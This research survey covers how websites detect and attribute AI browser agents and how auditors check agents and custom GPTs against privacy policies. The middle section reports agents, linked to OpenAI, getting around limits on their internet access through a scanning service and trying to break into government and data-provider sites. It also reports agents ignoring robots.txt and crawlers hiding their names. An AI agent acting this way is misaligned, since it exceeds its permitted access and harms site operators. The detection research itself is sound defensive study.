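A researcher who starts an agent herself knows which product it is, but one studying agents that other people started may have only a website's log. She first has to work out which visitors are agents and who operates them, and sometimes she can find a plausible answer only to the first question. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, noticed what looked like a single visitor crawling one of its sites for 13 hours from 14 home-internet addresses in an African city. It suspected that an agent was controlling an ordinary browser but had not confirmed this, and a home-internet address does not identify the agent's operator.

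### Names and addresses

A browser or crawler sends a user agent string, a short text that names the software, with every request. The large AI companies publish a separate name for each purpose. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) lists three from OpenAI: GPTBot collects training data, OAI-SearchBot builds a search index, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user asks for it. Anthropic's ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User follow the same pattern.

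A researcher can search a log for these names in minutes, but any program can send any name. She will also miss many browser agents, because they send the name of the browser they run in. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) notes that Perplexity's Comet appears in site logs as Chrome. (TollBit sells its services to publishers, so it benefits from their concern about hidden bots.)

A visitor can fake its name more easily than its network address, because the website sends its reply to that address. Some operators publish their address ranges or offer a tool for checking them. ChatGPT's agent opened a page that the software developer Simon Willison had set up to log visitors. Just over a minute later, a visitor calling itself Bingbot, Microsoft's search crawler, requested the same page. Willison entered the visitor's address in Microsoft's tool, which confirmed that it belonged to Bingbot.

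This check fails for agents that use somebody else's network. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six agents to their own test sites. Agents running on the researchers' machines shared the researchers' address. The cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern arrived from 35 and 34 networks respectively, apparently through home connections that proxy companies rent out. ChatGPT Agent always came from Cloudflare's network, which also carries traffic for many other companies.

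### Fingerprints of the connection and the browser

Before an encrypted connection starts, the visitor's software sends the website a list of the encryption methods it supports. The content and order of this list differ between programs, so the server can record a network fingerprint before sending a page. Once the page loads, a script can add browser traits such as screen size, fonts and the number of processor cores.

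These traits often describe the computer better than the agent. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Whose Agent Are You?* that six agents fell into two groups by the encryption method they preferred. But Chromium chooses this preference based on whether the computer has hardware support for one of the methods, so the same agent could change groups on another computer. On macOS, *FP-Agent* recorded an identical browser fingerprint for Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use. Its classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones, attributed all these visits to Atlas because Atlas had produced that fingerprint most often in the training data.

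Cloud agents are easier to recognise because their providers run them on similar machines. *FP-Agent* and Fayolle et al. both found that ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores and a 1280 by 960 pixel screen. But the provider can change these details at any time, and *FP-Agent* observed several different fingerprints from ChatGPT Agent during its experiments.

### How agents type, scroll and click

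*FP-Agent* is the most detailed study of agents' behaviour on a page. It ran 1,000 trials each of Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. The agents booked a flight, shopped and replied in a forum on the test site described earlier, where every visitor had its own address. The 56 students did the same three tasks on their own computers, producing 546 sessions. Three repetitions of each task per student would give only 504, so some students must have done more. The researchers computed 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features per session, trained classifiers on 80% of the sessions and tested them on the rest.

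They report F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of real cases found. A perfect score is 1.

| Features used | Tasks the classifier had seen | A task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Mouse movement separated people from agents most clearly. People's pointers left a continuous trail, whereas the agents' pointers jumped straight to each click. Typing distinguished agents from people and from one another. Some agents pasted text, while Manus typed with an average of 1.39 milliseconds between keys. People typed far more slowly and irregularly, and they often pressed one key before releasing the last.

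Behaviour depends on the task and the prompt, which explains the drop in the last column. Claude for Chrome normally filled in fields without keystrokes, but it typed when the forum prompt asked it to. Behaviour can also depend on the product or version. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text on the *FP-Agent* site, but Kang and colleagues found that their ChatGPT agent entered each character separately. They also describe pointer movement between clicks for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

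The behavioural classifier in *FP-Agent* needed about three minutes of data to reach its best accuracy, and most agents had already finished by then. Adding browser traits cut this to about one minute. The researchers also tried Cloudflare's free bot controls, which fully recognised only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. The comparison favours their classifier, since they had trained it on these same seven agents.

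### Two studies of several layers

Two studies from June 2026 combined evidence from several layers of a visit. Kang and colleagues recorded whole sessions, including behaviour, while Fayolle and colleagues left behaviour out to find out what a site can learn from a single visit.

| | Kang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | AutoGen, Browser Use, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Skyvern | Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, OpenClaw, Skyvern |
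| Other visitors | 30 people and three crawlers | The researchers, scrapers and browser-automation programs |
| Amount of data | 30 runs per agent | 1,383 visits in total |
| Accuracy from network address | Not tested | 60% |
| Accuracy from encryption settings | 77% | 45% |
| Accuracy from request headers | 82% | Included in browser traits |
| Accuracy from request timing | 86% | Not tested |
| Accuracy from browser traits | Not tested | 93% |
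| Accuracy from behaviour | 100% | Not tested |
| Accuracy from all layers | 100% | 99% |

The studies differ most on encryption settings, and much of that difference comes from their design. Fayolle and colleagues reduced the settings to one short code, whereas Kang and colleagues used 36 features. Kang and colleagues' average F1 score for encryption settings is 0.74 across all ten kinds of visitor, including three conventional crawlers that the classifier recognised every time, but only 0.58 across the six agents. The classifier never identified Gemini correctly from encryption settings or headers, because Gemini's connections looked almost the same as those of Claude and ChatGPT.

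The human visitors are a weakness in both studies. Kang and colleagues had their 30 participants use the researchers' laptop to protect their privacy. The "human" network fingerprint is therefore mostly that of one laptop, and the high score for recognising people from it (0.97) would probably not hold for people using their own devices. In the study by Fayolle and colleagues, the only human visitors were the researchers, using two Linux machines.

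Both studies agree that no single network layer is enough to identify an agent. Fayolle and colleagues found that agents in the cloud were generally easier to identify than agents on a user's machine. A local agent uses its owner's address and often their normal browser, so a site has to rely on finer browser traits or behaviour. Neither study tested whether its classifier would still work on later versions of the agents.

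### Why laboratory accuracy does not carry over

These experiments all tested the classifier only on kinds of visitor that were in its training data. On the open web, a visitor may be an agent missing from that data, and the classifier will still assign it one of the labels from training.

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models do tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon through the same browser-control software, then tried to identify each model from its actions and their timing. The F1 score reached 0.96 for the most recognisable model, but the classifier's performance fell almost to chance on sessions that used different control software. The fingerprint therefore depends on both the model and the software, and a new version of either may require new training data.

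They also left one model at a time out of the training data and tested whether the classifier could flag its sessions as unfamiliar. They measured the probability that the classifier rates an unfamiliar session as stranger than a familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. Most models scored above 0.6. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, although it had the highest F1 score when it was included in training. A classifier can therefore mistake a new agent for one it was trained on, even if it would easily recognise that agent after training on it.

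Real human visitors are also more varied than 56 students. Someone who navigates by keyboard leaves no mouse trail, and a password manager fills in a form instantly. A site with mostly human visitors will have many such cases, and even a low error rate can then produce more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose a site has 100,000 visits, and agents make 1,000 of them. A classifier recognises 99% of the agent visits and wrongly flags 1% of the human visits. It flags 990 agent visits and 990 human visits, so half of its flags are wrong. If agents make only 100 of the visits, it flags 99 agent visits and 999 human visits, and about nine in ten flags are wrong.

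A perfect laboratory score does not rule this out. The test set in *FP-Agent* contained about 109 human sessions, a fifth of 546. Even with no errors in 109 independent sessions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.7%, at 95% confidence. Sessions by the same student are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. At a rate of 2.7%, the site with 1,000 agent visits would also flag about 2,670 people, and nearly three quarters of its alarms would be wrong.

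A researcher who only needs the share of agents, and not a verdict on each visit, can correct for these errors:

share of agents = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the first example, the classifier flags 1.98% of visits, and the formula gives (0.0198 − 0.01) ÷ (0.99 − 0.01), or 1%, which is correct. But if the false-alarm rate on this site is 2% rather than 1%, the estimate falls to zero. The researcher therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on traffic like the site's own.

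Published traffic statistics are little help in estimating the share of traffic that comes from agents. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that Cloudflare classed 57.5% of requests for web pages as automated in June 2026, but this figure does not separate agents from crawlers and other programs.

### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth lets an agent's operator identify itself with a cryptographic signature. The operator keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key at a standard location on its website. The agent includes that website's address in each request and signs parts of the request with the private key. The visited site fetches the public key and checks the signature, which only someone with the private key could have produced. The check fails if anyone has changed a signed part in transit. Chowdhury reports that a working group of the IETF, which develops internet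 standards, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026.

A signed request is much stronger evidence than a fingerprint, but it identifies only the operator. It does not show who the user is, whether they authorised the visit, or what the operator will do with the page. Chowdhury proposes an extension in which the agent also signs its purpose and can present proof that it acts for a particular user. He acknowledges that a signature shows who declared a purpose, but not whether the declaration is true. Signatures in his design expire within five minutes and work only once, to prevent an eavesdropper from reusing a copied request.

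Signing is voluntary. Fayolle and colleagues found signature headers in ChatGPT Agent's requests, but *FP-Agent* lists Atlas, from the same company, among the agents that do not sign their requests, along with Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern. An unsigned visit is therefore no evidence that the visitor is a person. A study restricted to signed visits would describe only operators willing to be identified, who may behave better than the rest.

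### Who obeys robots.txt

A website can publish a robots.txt file that asks named crawlers to avoid listed pages, but the file does not block access. To measure whether crawlers comply, a researcher needs to know which sites make such requests. Mehri and colleagues read the files of 569 startup websites on 7 October 2026. Eighteen sites asked at least one training crawler to avoid some or all of the pages the researchers checked, five asked this of a crawler that fetches pages for users, and three asked it of a search crawler.

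News sites exclude AI crawlers much more often than startups do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file excluded at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A crawler that mostly visits startups' sites would encounter few exclusions to disobey, so its record would look better than that of an equally careless crawler on news sites.

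Researchers can test whether a training crawler obeys rules by publishing one on their own server, waiting until the crawler has read it, and checking whether it later requests a forbidden page. Mehri and colleagues cite a controlled study by Kim and colleagues, in which compliance varied by type of crawler and fell as the rules became stricter. Such studies usually identify crawlers by the names they declare, so violations by an impostor calling itself GPTBot count against OpenAI, and a company that crawls under a false name doesn't appear in the results.

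Agents acting for a user seem less likely to obey robots.txt. Fayolle and colleagues tested 12 tools on a site whose robots.txt disallowed bots. Only Scrapy, a scraping program that obeys such files by default, stopped. All six agents went ahead, but the researchers had told them to visit that site, so this is not evidence that the same companies' training crawlers disobey robots.txt.

People disagree about whether such an agent should obey a site's exclusion rules. Chowdhury recounts that in August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had excluded its declared crawler. Cloudflare sells bot controls, so it has a commercial interest in such accusations.

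The reply to such complaints is that an agent fetching a page at its user's request acts as her assistant. She could open the page in her own browser regardless of robots.txt, so software acting for her should be able to open it too. Chowdhury's proposal partly supports this view. It treats agents that act for a particular person as a separate class, which should inherit that person's access rights, such as a newspaper subscription.

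The argument is convincing when an agent fetches a single page that a person asked for. It is weaker if the operator also keeps the page for a search index or for training, and it does not justify giving a false name. If agents identified themselves, a site could admit assistants while excluding training crawlers. A site cannot tell from its log alone whether the argument applies to a particular request, because the log contains the request but not the prompt, if any, that led to it.

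### Whose agents made 30,000 scans?

Public logs can contain traces of agents' activity on websites that the researcher does not run. For example, the security service urlquery.net scans web addresses for its users and publishes the reports. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) analysed these reports for Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, and identified about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that potentially came from agents. The agents appear to have used the service to get around limits on their internet access while searching for statistics. On three occasions in May and June 2026, they also tried to break into the websites of public data providers.

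Cable and colleagues compared the scans with an earlier case to find out whose agents these were. Other investigators had discovered a large group of agents working together on an obscure wiki, and OpenAI had confirmed that the agents were its own. Many of the scans concerned the same data sources as the wiki activity, and the agents used similar methods. One distinctive type of scan also dropped sharply on the same day as the wiki activity did. On this basis, the researchers linked the attempts to break into Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare to OpenAI's agents. They did not directly link the third break-in attempt, against the University of New Mexico's digital library.

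Shared targets alone would be weak evidence, because several developers could give their agents the same question. The simultaneous collapse is stronger evidence, because unrelated operators would rarely stop on the same day. OpenAI's confirmation concerned the wiki agents, so it supports the attribution of the scans only as far as the two sets of activity match. The researchers consider the evidence from 6 March 2026 onwards stronger than that from November 2025, when the attempts were simpler and could have come from different agents.

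A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from a Portuguese web archive and described failed attempts against the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026), Transluce does "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", although they resemble the earlier activity. The data the agents wanted from the US site appeared to match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark. The match suggests what the agents were doing but doesn't identify who ran them, because other developers can use the same benchmark. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists another case, from October, in which the model and operator are unknown.

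The public record also has gaps. Cable and colleagues found no sign that any of the three attempts had succeeded, but they could not examine private scans or anything the agents did outside urlquery.net. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had tried to enter four government websites and succeeded with one (Сизов, 2026, *Протягом місяців агенти OpenAI атакували онлайн-бази даних, щоб знайти маловідомі факти*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report). Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*, adds that the agent accessed non-public government information. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. An analyst with only the public scans would have concluded that every attempt had failed.

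Others have since counted more targets. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security company Asymmetric Security identified 55 targeted websites between March and September, and that most of the data collected was public. *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (Hale, 2026) describes another case, covering three months. One agent can request many scans, so neither 16,000 nor 30,000 is the number of agents or tasks.

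The agents behind these scans were probably not in public use. Сизов writes that the tasks may have been training or evaluation exercises, and that the prime minister described the Australian break-in as apparently part of an evaluation of information retrieval. No published evidence suggests that customers started the agents. The scans are therefore evidence of what a developer's agents did on the open internet, but not of how often deployed agents behave this way.

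### The limits of a single listening server

Agents that never used urlquery.net did not appear in its reports. Similarly, a researcher who sets up a server and waits for visitors learns only about those that find it. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) describe a server that imitated AI services, including programs for running models and an MCP tool server. They ran it for eight weeks between May and July 2026 and recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. They write that observations from one location over a short period cannot support claims about a whole population.

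The data cover only one server, and the large number of requests does not make up for that. Five networks sent 61% of the requests, so a change in one network's activity could alter the overall results. Most addresses (71%) sent only one request, which leaves little behaviour from which to recognise an agent. The number of addresses is also a poor measure of the number of visitors, since one operator can use many addresses.

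The choice of service to imitate also affects who visits. Many visitors to the server's imitation of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, asked for small models. They may have specifically wanted small models, but Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that an Ollama server attracts tools that already expect them. A researcher could measure how much the results vary between servers by running twenty of them on different networks, imitating different services. Running a single server for longer would not give her an estimate of that variation.

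## Checking behaviour against privacy policies and platform rules

Suppose an auditor has recorded that a restaurant-booking tool receives the user's phone number. To find out whether the tool's privacy policy covers this, she first picks out the policy's sentences about data. She then maps both these sentences and the recorded items to a fixed list of data types, because developers and lawyers use many words for the same thing. For example, "city, state" and the French "nom de la commune" both become "location". Finally, she compares each item with each sentence and labels the match.

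Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025) used five labels in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*. The examples below apply them to the phone number under five invented policies.

| Wording of the policy | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We collect your phone number to confirm bookings." | Clear | Names the item |
| "We collect the contact details you give us." | Vague | Covers the item with a broader term |
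| "We collect your name and e-mail address." | Omitted | Nothing covers a phone number |
| "We collect no personal data. We use your personal data to improve our service." | Ambiguous | The two sentences contradict each other |
| "We never collect phone numbers." | Incorrect | Denies the collection |

Wu and colleagues label each item against each sentence of the policy and keep the most favourable label, in the order clear, vague, ambiguous, incorrect, omitted. They count the first two as consistent with the policy and the other three as inconsistent. This gives companies the benefit of the doubt, because phone numbers can still be labelled clear when the policy says in one sentence that the company collects them and in another that it doesn't.

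The boundaries between labels are debatable. Wu and colleagues illustrate "omitted" with a tool that collects e-mail addresses under the policy "We only collect user name and mailing address". The word "only" rules out e-mail addresses, so "incorrect" would fit at least as well. The choice doesn't affect the total number of inconsistent items, but accusing a company of a false statement is more serious than accusing it of an omission. An auditor should therefore keep the policy sentence on which each label is based.

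### What custom GPTs asked for

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions, files and tools. Some include Actions, which connect the GPT to an outside service such as a calendar or a recipe database. Each Action includes a description of its inputs in ordinary language. OpenAI required each Action to link to a privacy policy, but did not require a policy for the GPT as a whole. ChatGPT did not show users which Actions a GPT contained, so they could not easily tell whose policy to read.

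Wu and colleagues crawled 119,274 GPTs in May 2024, mostly through third-party catalogues because OpenAI offered no complete list. Only 4.6% of the GPTs had Actions, and there were 4,592 distinct Actions among them. Three people labelled 1,000 descriptions of the Actions' declared inputs by hand, according to the type of data. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labelled the rest, using the five most similar hand-labelled descriptions as examples for each one. The final list had 145 data types. Reviewers checked 2,013 random descriptions and found that about 92% had the correct type.

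Nearly half of the Actions requested at least five items of data, and some requested more than their function needed. In a GPT called Healthy Chef, the Action that looked up recipes received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, while the Action that supplied advertisements received the entire query, including details about the user's health.

The language model read the policies in three steps. First, it judged each sentence separately to find those about data collection. It then received all of these sentences together as context. Finally, it took the collected items one at a time and labelled each against every sentence. Wu and colleagues chose this procedure because language models are less reliable when they handle a long document all at once.

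Many of the policies were useless regardless of the model used to analyze them. About 39% appeared under more than one Action. Among those that appeared at least four times, the most common were policies for outside services such as GitHub or Google, followed by empty pages. A few policy links led to a tracking pixel, an invisible image that records visitors.

Wu and colleagues report that only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed their data collection, but their detailed results show that this figure includes Actions with vague disclosures. One had 20 vague matches and no clear ones. The figure is better described as the share of Actions for which the model found no inconsistent item, and the share with only clear disclosures must be smaller.

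The model's errors probably push the figure in the other direction. Two people checked its decisions on 625 items from 113 Actions and found that it had correctly classified 87.4% of them as consistent or inconsistent. It found 98.8% of the inconsistent items, and 86.6% of the items it flagged were inconsistent. If these three figures describe the same items, about 150 of the 625 were properly disclosed, and the model wrongly flagged roughly 70 of those, nearly half, as undisclosed.

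The 5.8% figure is the share of Actions with consistent policies, and a single wrong flag excludes an Action from it. If the model had a 50% chance of recognising each disclosure, an Action with five properly disclosed items would pass only about 3% of the time. Errors within one policy tend to occur together, so the real effect is smaller, but the true share could still be well above 5.8%.

### Passwords and other forbidden data

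OpenAI's rules prohibited Actions from collecting passwords, API keys (codes that give a program access to an account) and similar credentials. Wu and colleagues write that 9.1% of GPTs contained an Action that did so, but this is a percentage of only the GPTs with Actions. About 5,490 GPTs had Actions, or 4.6% of those crawled, so about 500 GPTs, or 0.4% of those crawled, contained an Action that collected prohibited credentials.

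Most of these GPTs (6.1% of GPTs with Actions) asked for API keys. Only 0.7%, or about 38, asked for a password. One of them, a task manager called Cax TaskPal, asked for the researchers' username and password for OAuth, even though OAuth is designed to give an app access to an account without revealing the password to it.

### Why a second study found 15%

*Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, by Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, studied the same ecosystem in the same spring. The researchers started with 343,122 GPTs, of which 8,192 had Actions, and could extract the declared inputs of 5,286. These GPTs had 44,102 input fields, about 35% of which were for personal data.

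To compare these parameters with the policies, Carrillo and colleagues used a program to extract the policies' statements about data, then a language model to map those statements to data types. They rated disclosure as complete if the policy explicitly mentioned every type of personal data the GPT could send, partial if it mentioned only some or used general terms, and broken if it mentioned none or the policy link didn't work. Disclosure was complete for 792 GPTs (15%), partial for 42.7% and broken for 37.9%. They could not process the rest because the policies were not in English.

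| | Wu and colleagues | Carrillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One Action | One GPT with at least one Action |
| Data compared with the policy | All declared inputs, including search terms and settings | Personal data only |
| Broad wording in the policy | Consistent | Partial |
| No personal data requested | Judged on the other inputs | Can count as complete |
| Share with full disclosure | 5.8% | 15% |

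The fourth row matters most. Of the 792 GPTs with complete disclosure, 753 sent no personal data, so they had nothing to disclose. The other 39 requested personal data and disclosed all of it. Roughly 3,900 GPTs in the sample requested some personal data, so the rate of complete disclosure among them was about 1%. This figure, rather than the 15%, shows how often GPTs that take personal data fully disclose it to their users.

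The result also depends on whether a study counts Actions or GPTs. A popular Action with a poor policy counts once in the study by Wu and colleagues, but it can count hundreds of times in a study of GPTs. Carrillo and colleagues found only 2,140 different policies among 3,400 GPTs.

This kind of comparison doesn't work for parameters that take the user's whole message, because a message can contain any type of data and the auditor can't list in advance what the policy should mention. Carrillo and colleagues found such parameters in 1,831 GPTs, about 0.5% of which acknowledged the practice in their policies.

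OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* announces the retirement of custom GPTs on all ChatGPT plans and recommends plugins as replacements. *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet* (Januschewsky, 2026) gives the date as 11 December 2026, or 28 February 2027 for Enterprise customers with an approved extension. A GPT's instructions and files can move to a plugin, but its Actions cannot, so owners have to rebuild the part that both studies examined. The percentages describe the spring of 2024 and can't be generalised to plugins, but the method still works on any platform where tools declare their inputs.

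### Checking an agent while it runs

A declared input shows what data an Action requests, but the data it receives also depends on the user's prompt and the model. Carrillo and colleagues tested this by recreating three Actions on their own servers. The weather Action received only the location the user had typed. An Action with a field for the original request received the entire prompt, including names, although the field's description included an instruction to mask them. The third Action, for writing CVs, had many fields for personal details, and the model filled in every one it could from the prompt. The declared inputs were a good guide to the data these Actions received, but three cases are too few to generalise from.

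AudAgent, the checking tool introduced earlier, examines what an agent actually sends. It works with agents whose control program runs on the user's machine, where it can read the messages to the model and the tools. Zheng and colleagues designed it to work in four steps:

1. Four language models each convert the privacy policy into a list of entries. An entry contains a data type, how the company collects it, for what purpose, who may receive it and how long the company keeps it.
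2. AudAgent keeps the data types that at least three of the four models found.
3. As the agent runs, a program called Presidio searches its messages for personal data. Presidio runs on the user's own machine, so the check itself discloses nothing.
4. AudAgent compares each detected item with the entries. It uses a hierarchy of terms, so that an e-mail address counts as "contact information". It reports a violation if a condition fails or if no entry covers the item, and it can block the message.

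The voting in the second step is meant to make the policy reading more reliable. Zheng and colleagues calculate that if each model is right 80% of the time and three out of four find an entry, the entry is correct with a probability of 94%:

1 ÷ (1 + (0.2 ÷ 0.8)²) = 0.94

The exponent is the vote margin, three minus one. The calculation assumes that the models make mistakes independently, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation. Models trained on similar text are likely to misread the same clause in the same way.

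Voting can also discard a correct reading. OpenAI's policy mentions temporary chats in its section on retention, but only DeepSeek's model listed them as a data type, so the vote removed them. Zheng and colleagues estimate each model's accuracy by comparing its output with the result of the vote, which gives DeepSeek the highest score (0.98). This score measures agreement with the other models, and the researchers did not compare the result of the vote with a lawyer's reading of the policy.

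Detection is the weaker part of AudAgent. On 100 test prompts, it found 75% of the personal data, and 86% of its detections were correct, for an F1 score of 0.80. On 100 samples from a harder collection, it found 52%, and 64% of its detections were correct, for an F1 score of 0.57. AudAgent cannot report a violation for data it didn't detect, so a run without warnings is weak evidence of compliance. Zheng and colleagues prove that AudAgent never wrongly reports compliance if it detects all the sensitive data the policy covers, but it did not do so in their tests.

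Some of AudAgent's conditions are also crude. It counts an item as relevant to the purpose if the agent uses the item again later in the task. An agent that types an unnecessary phone number into an optional field would therefore pass. AudAgent measures retention by how long an item keeps reappearing in the agent's messages, so it can't detect copies on a company's servers.

Zheng and colleagues also tested how four agents handled a US Social Security number. The user asked each agent to search the web for the number and, separately, to save it to a file using a tool that actually ran a web search. All four agents refused the search request. When asked to save the number, the agent running on GPT-4o refused, and the one running on DeepSeek V3.2-Exp warned the user and asked for confirmation. The agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash went ahead.

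The test shows that an agent's caution can depend on a tool's label. But the test is harsh, because the agents had no way to detect that the tool was disguised, and saving a user's own number at her request is not obviously wrong. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are also poor evidence about the agents on sale at the end of 2026.

AgentPrivAudit, a newer checker built by Wang and Zhang, lists the information in each batch of records the agent opens instead of relying on a fixed set of detectable data types. Before the agent sends anything out, the checker compares the message with this list and lets it through, makes it less specific or blocks it. This should help with facts that have no standard format, such as a divorce mentioned in an e-mail, which a search for names and numbers would miss.

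### Four standards for the same flow

An agent can breach its own privacy policy, the rules of the platform that hosts it, the user's instructions or the law. Different parties write these standards, and a single data flow often complies with some but breaches others.

In one AudAgent experiment, a user gave an agent the e-mail address of a friend called Bob and asked it to find out more about him. The user had also set a rule against sending personal e-mail addresses to outside tools. The agent, which ran on a Claude model, sent Bob's address to a web search tool. AudAgent's check against Anthropic's privacy policy found no violation, because the policy allowed the agent to collect and process Bob's data, but its check against the user's rule found that sending the address to the search tool broke that rule.

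The address belongs to Bob, not the user, which raises a further legal question. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* that the European Union's data protection law prohibits processing personal data without one of six legal grounds, the most common of which is consent. The user's consent is not Bob's, so a company subject to that law would need some other ground to process his address.

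A GPT that discloses its data collection can still break platform rules. Carrillo and colleagues rated disclosure as complete for two GPTs that asked for passwords. If the ratings are right, both GPTs followed their own policies but broke OpenAI's ban on collecting passwords. Conversely, an Action that secretly collects shopping preferences may contradict its own policy without breaking any platform rule about data types.

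Legal conclusions require more care than the other three. Zheng and colleagues cite the US Privacy Act of 1974 as a reason third parties should not process Social Security numbers, but that act mainly governs federal agencies, not private companies. Lawfulness can also depend on the user's choices. Under California's privacy law, people can refuse the sale and sharing of their data through Global Privacy Control, a signal the browser attaches to its requests. A chatbot that sends a conversation title to an advertising company might be acting lawfully for one Californian but not for another who has switched the signal on. The auditor should therefore record the user's location and settings with each flow and, in most cases, report only a possible breach for a lawyer to assess.

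### Do vague policies make compliance too easy?

Ranking companies by the number of times they breach their own privacy policies would reward vaguer policies. A company whose policy covers "information you provide" can collect anything the user types without breaching it, while a company that lists ten data types breaches its policy by collecting an eleventh.

AudAgent loses some of the distinctions in a privacy policy. It treats a broad term as permission for everything beneath it in the hierarchy, and it reduces all purposes to "relevant" or "irrelevant". When Zheng and colleagues converted OpenAI's policy, its six purposes became two and its three retention conditions became one.

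Vagueness about recipients matters as much as vagueness about data types. Jazlan and colleagues compared the traffic of 20 chatbots with the chatbots' privacy policies. All 20 policies mentioned collecting data for purposes such as analytics, advertising or support. Eight described only categories of recipients or purposes and did not name the third parties in the traffic. Claude's and OpenRouter's policies were much more specific, a difference that a check limited to data types would have missed.

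Broad wording is sometimes the most accurate description. If a tool receives the user's whole message, "we collect everything you type" is true, and a list of data types would be incomplete. Wu and colleagues found that a third of their model's errors concerned user queries, and in some of these the model did not classify such a sentence as a disclosure. The "vague" label therefore covers both evasive policies and honest ones about open-ended services.

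The objection is convincing against any single compliance rate that counts vague matches as successes. It is much weaker if the auditor reports clear and vague matches separately and also checks the data flow against the user's instructions and the platform's rules, which the company cannot loosen by rewriting its policy.

### When a language model judges the match

Policies are long and numerous, so large audits use language models to read them, and the choice of model can change the result. When Carrillo and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort parameters into types of personal data, its average F1 score was 0.61. A much smaller model they trained on 775 hand-labelled parameters scored 0.87. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o similar examples with each question and reported a higher score, but theirs was the share of correct answers, which is not directly comparable with an average F1 score because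 the latter gives rare data types as much weight as common ones.

A quarter of the mistakes that Wu and colleagues found came from different words for the same thing, such as "sex" in the policy and "gender" in the Action. An auditor can fix some of these by adding synonyms to the list of data types. Wrong judgments about whether a disclosure was appropriate are harder to fix. *PrivacyFlow* reports a test in which the scoring marked 91 of the system's actions as privacy failures, but on closer review the researchers considered only 47 of them to be real failures by the agent.

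That second check also calls for caution because the researchers were reviewing their own system. They describe rechecking the failures but not the passes, and rechecking only failures can raise a score but not lower it. Auditors should have people label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged items, without showing them the model's answer.

Privacy policies change, so an auditor should save a dated copy of the policy on the day she records the traffic. A data flow that breached one version may comply with the next. Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* describes updates that widened data sharing within large companies. LinkedIn, for example, began sharing data with other Microsoft businesses to personalise advertisements.

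### Can users refuse?

Laws in 21 US states give people the right to opt out of the sale and sharing of their personal data (Sherman and Kraczon, 2026, *Good Luck Opting Out*). In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues examined which of these choices AI companies offer. They started with 22 large technology and AI companies, found that 18 had a publicly available assistant or a platform for building agents, and studied 30 products. A language model collected privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation, a second agent checked the pages, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

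They found 788 controls, meaning settings or requests that let someone stop or limit what a product does. Many products still lacked some of the most relevant ones.

| What the user can refuse | Products with a documented control |
|---|---|
| Sale or sharing of data for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Use of data for analytics or product improvement | 7 of 29 |
| Human review of conversations | 6 of 30 |

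(The denominators differ because some controls do not apply to every product.)

A missing control is not necessarily a breach. A company that never shares data for advertising doesn't need an opt-out, and the table doesn't distinguish such companies from those that share data and offer no choice. Comparing the table with recorded traffic would be more informative, because it could identify products that send data to advertising companies without a documented way to refuse.

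Some of the controls were weaker than their names suggest. Claude keeps "incognito" chats for 30 days, Gemini keeps "temporary" chats for 72 hours, and Perplexity keeps "incognito" threads for 24 hours. Only 40% of the controls had a documented default state, so users often could not tell whether they had already agreed to something. EPIC's *AI firms use same deceptive opt-out tactics as data brokers* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI do not clearly link their opt-out forms from their homepages or privacy policies.

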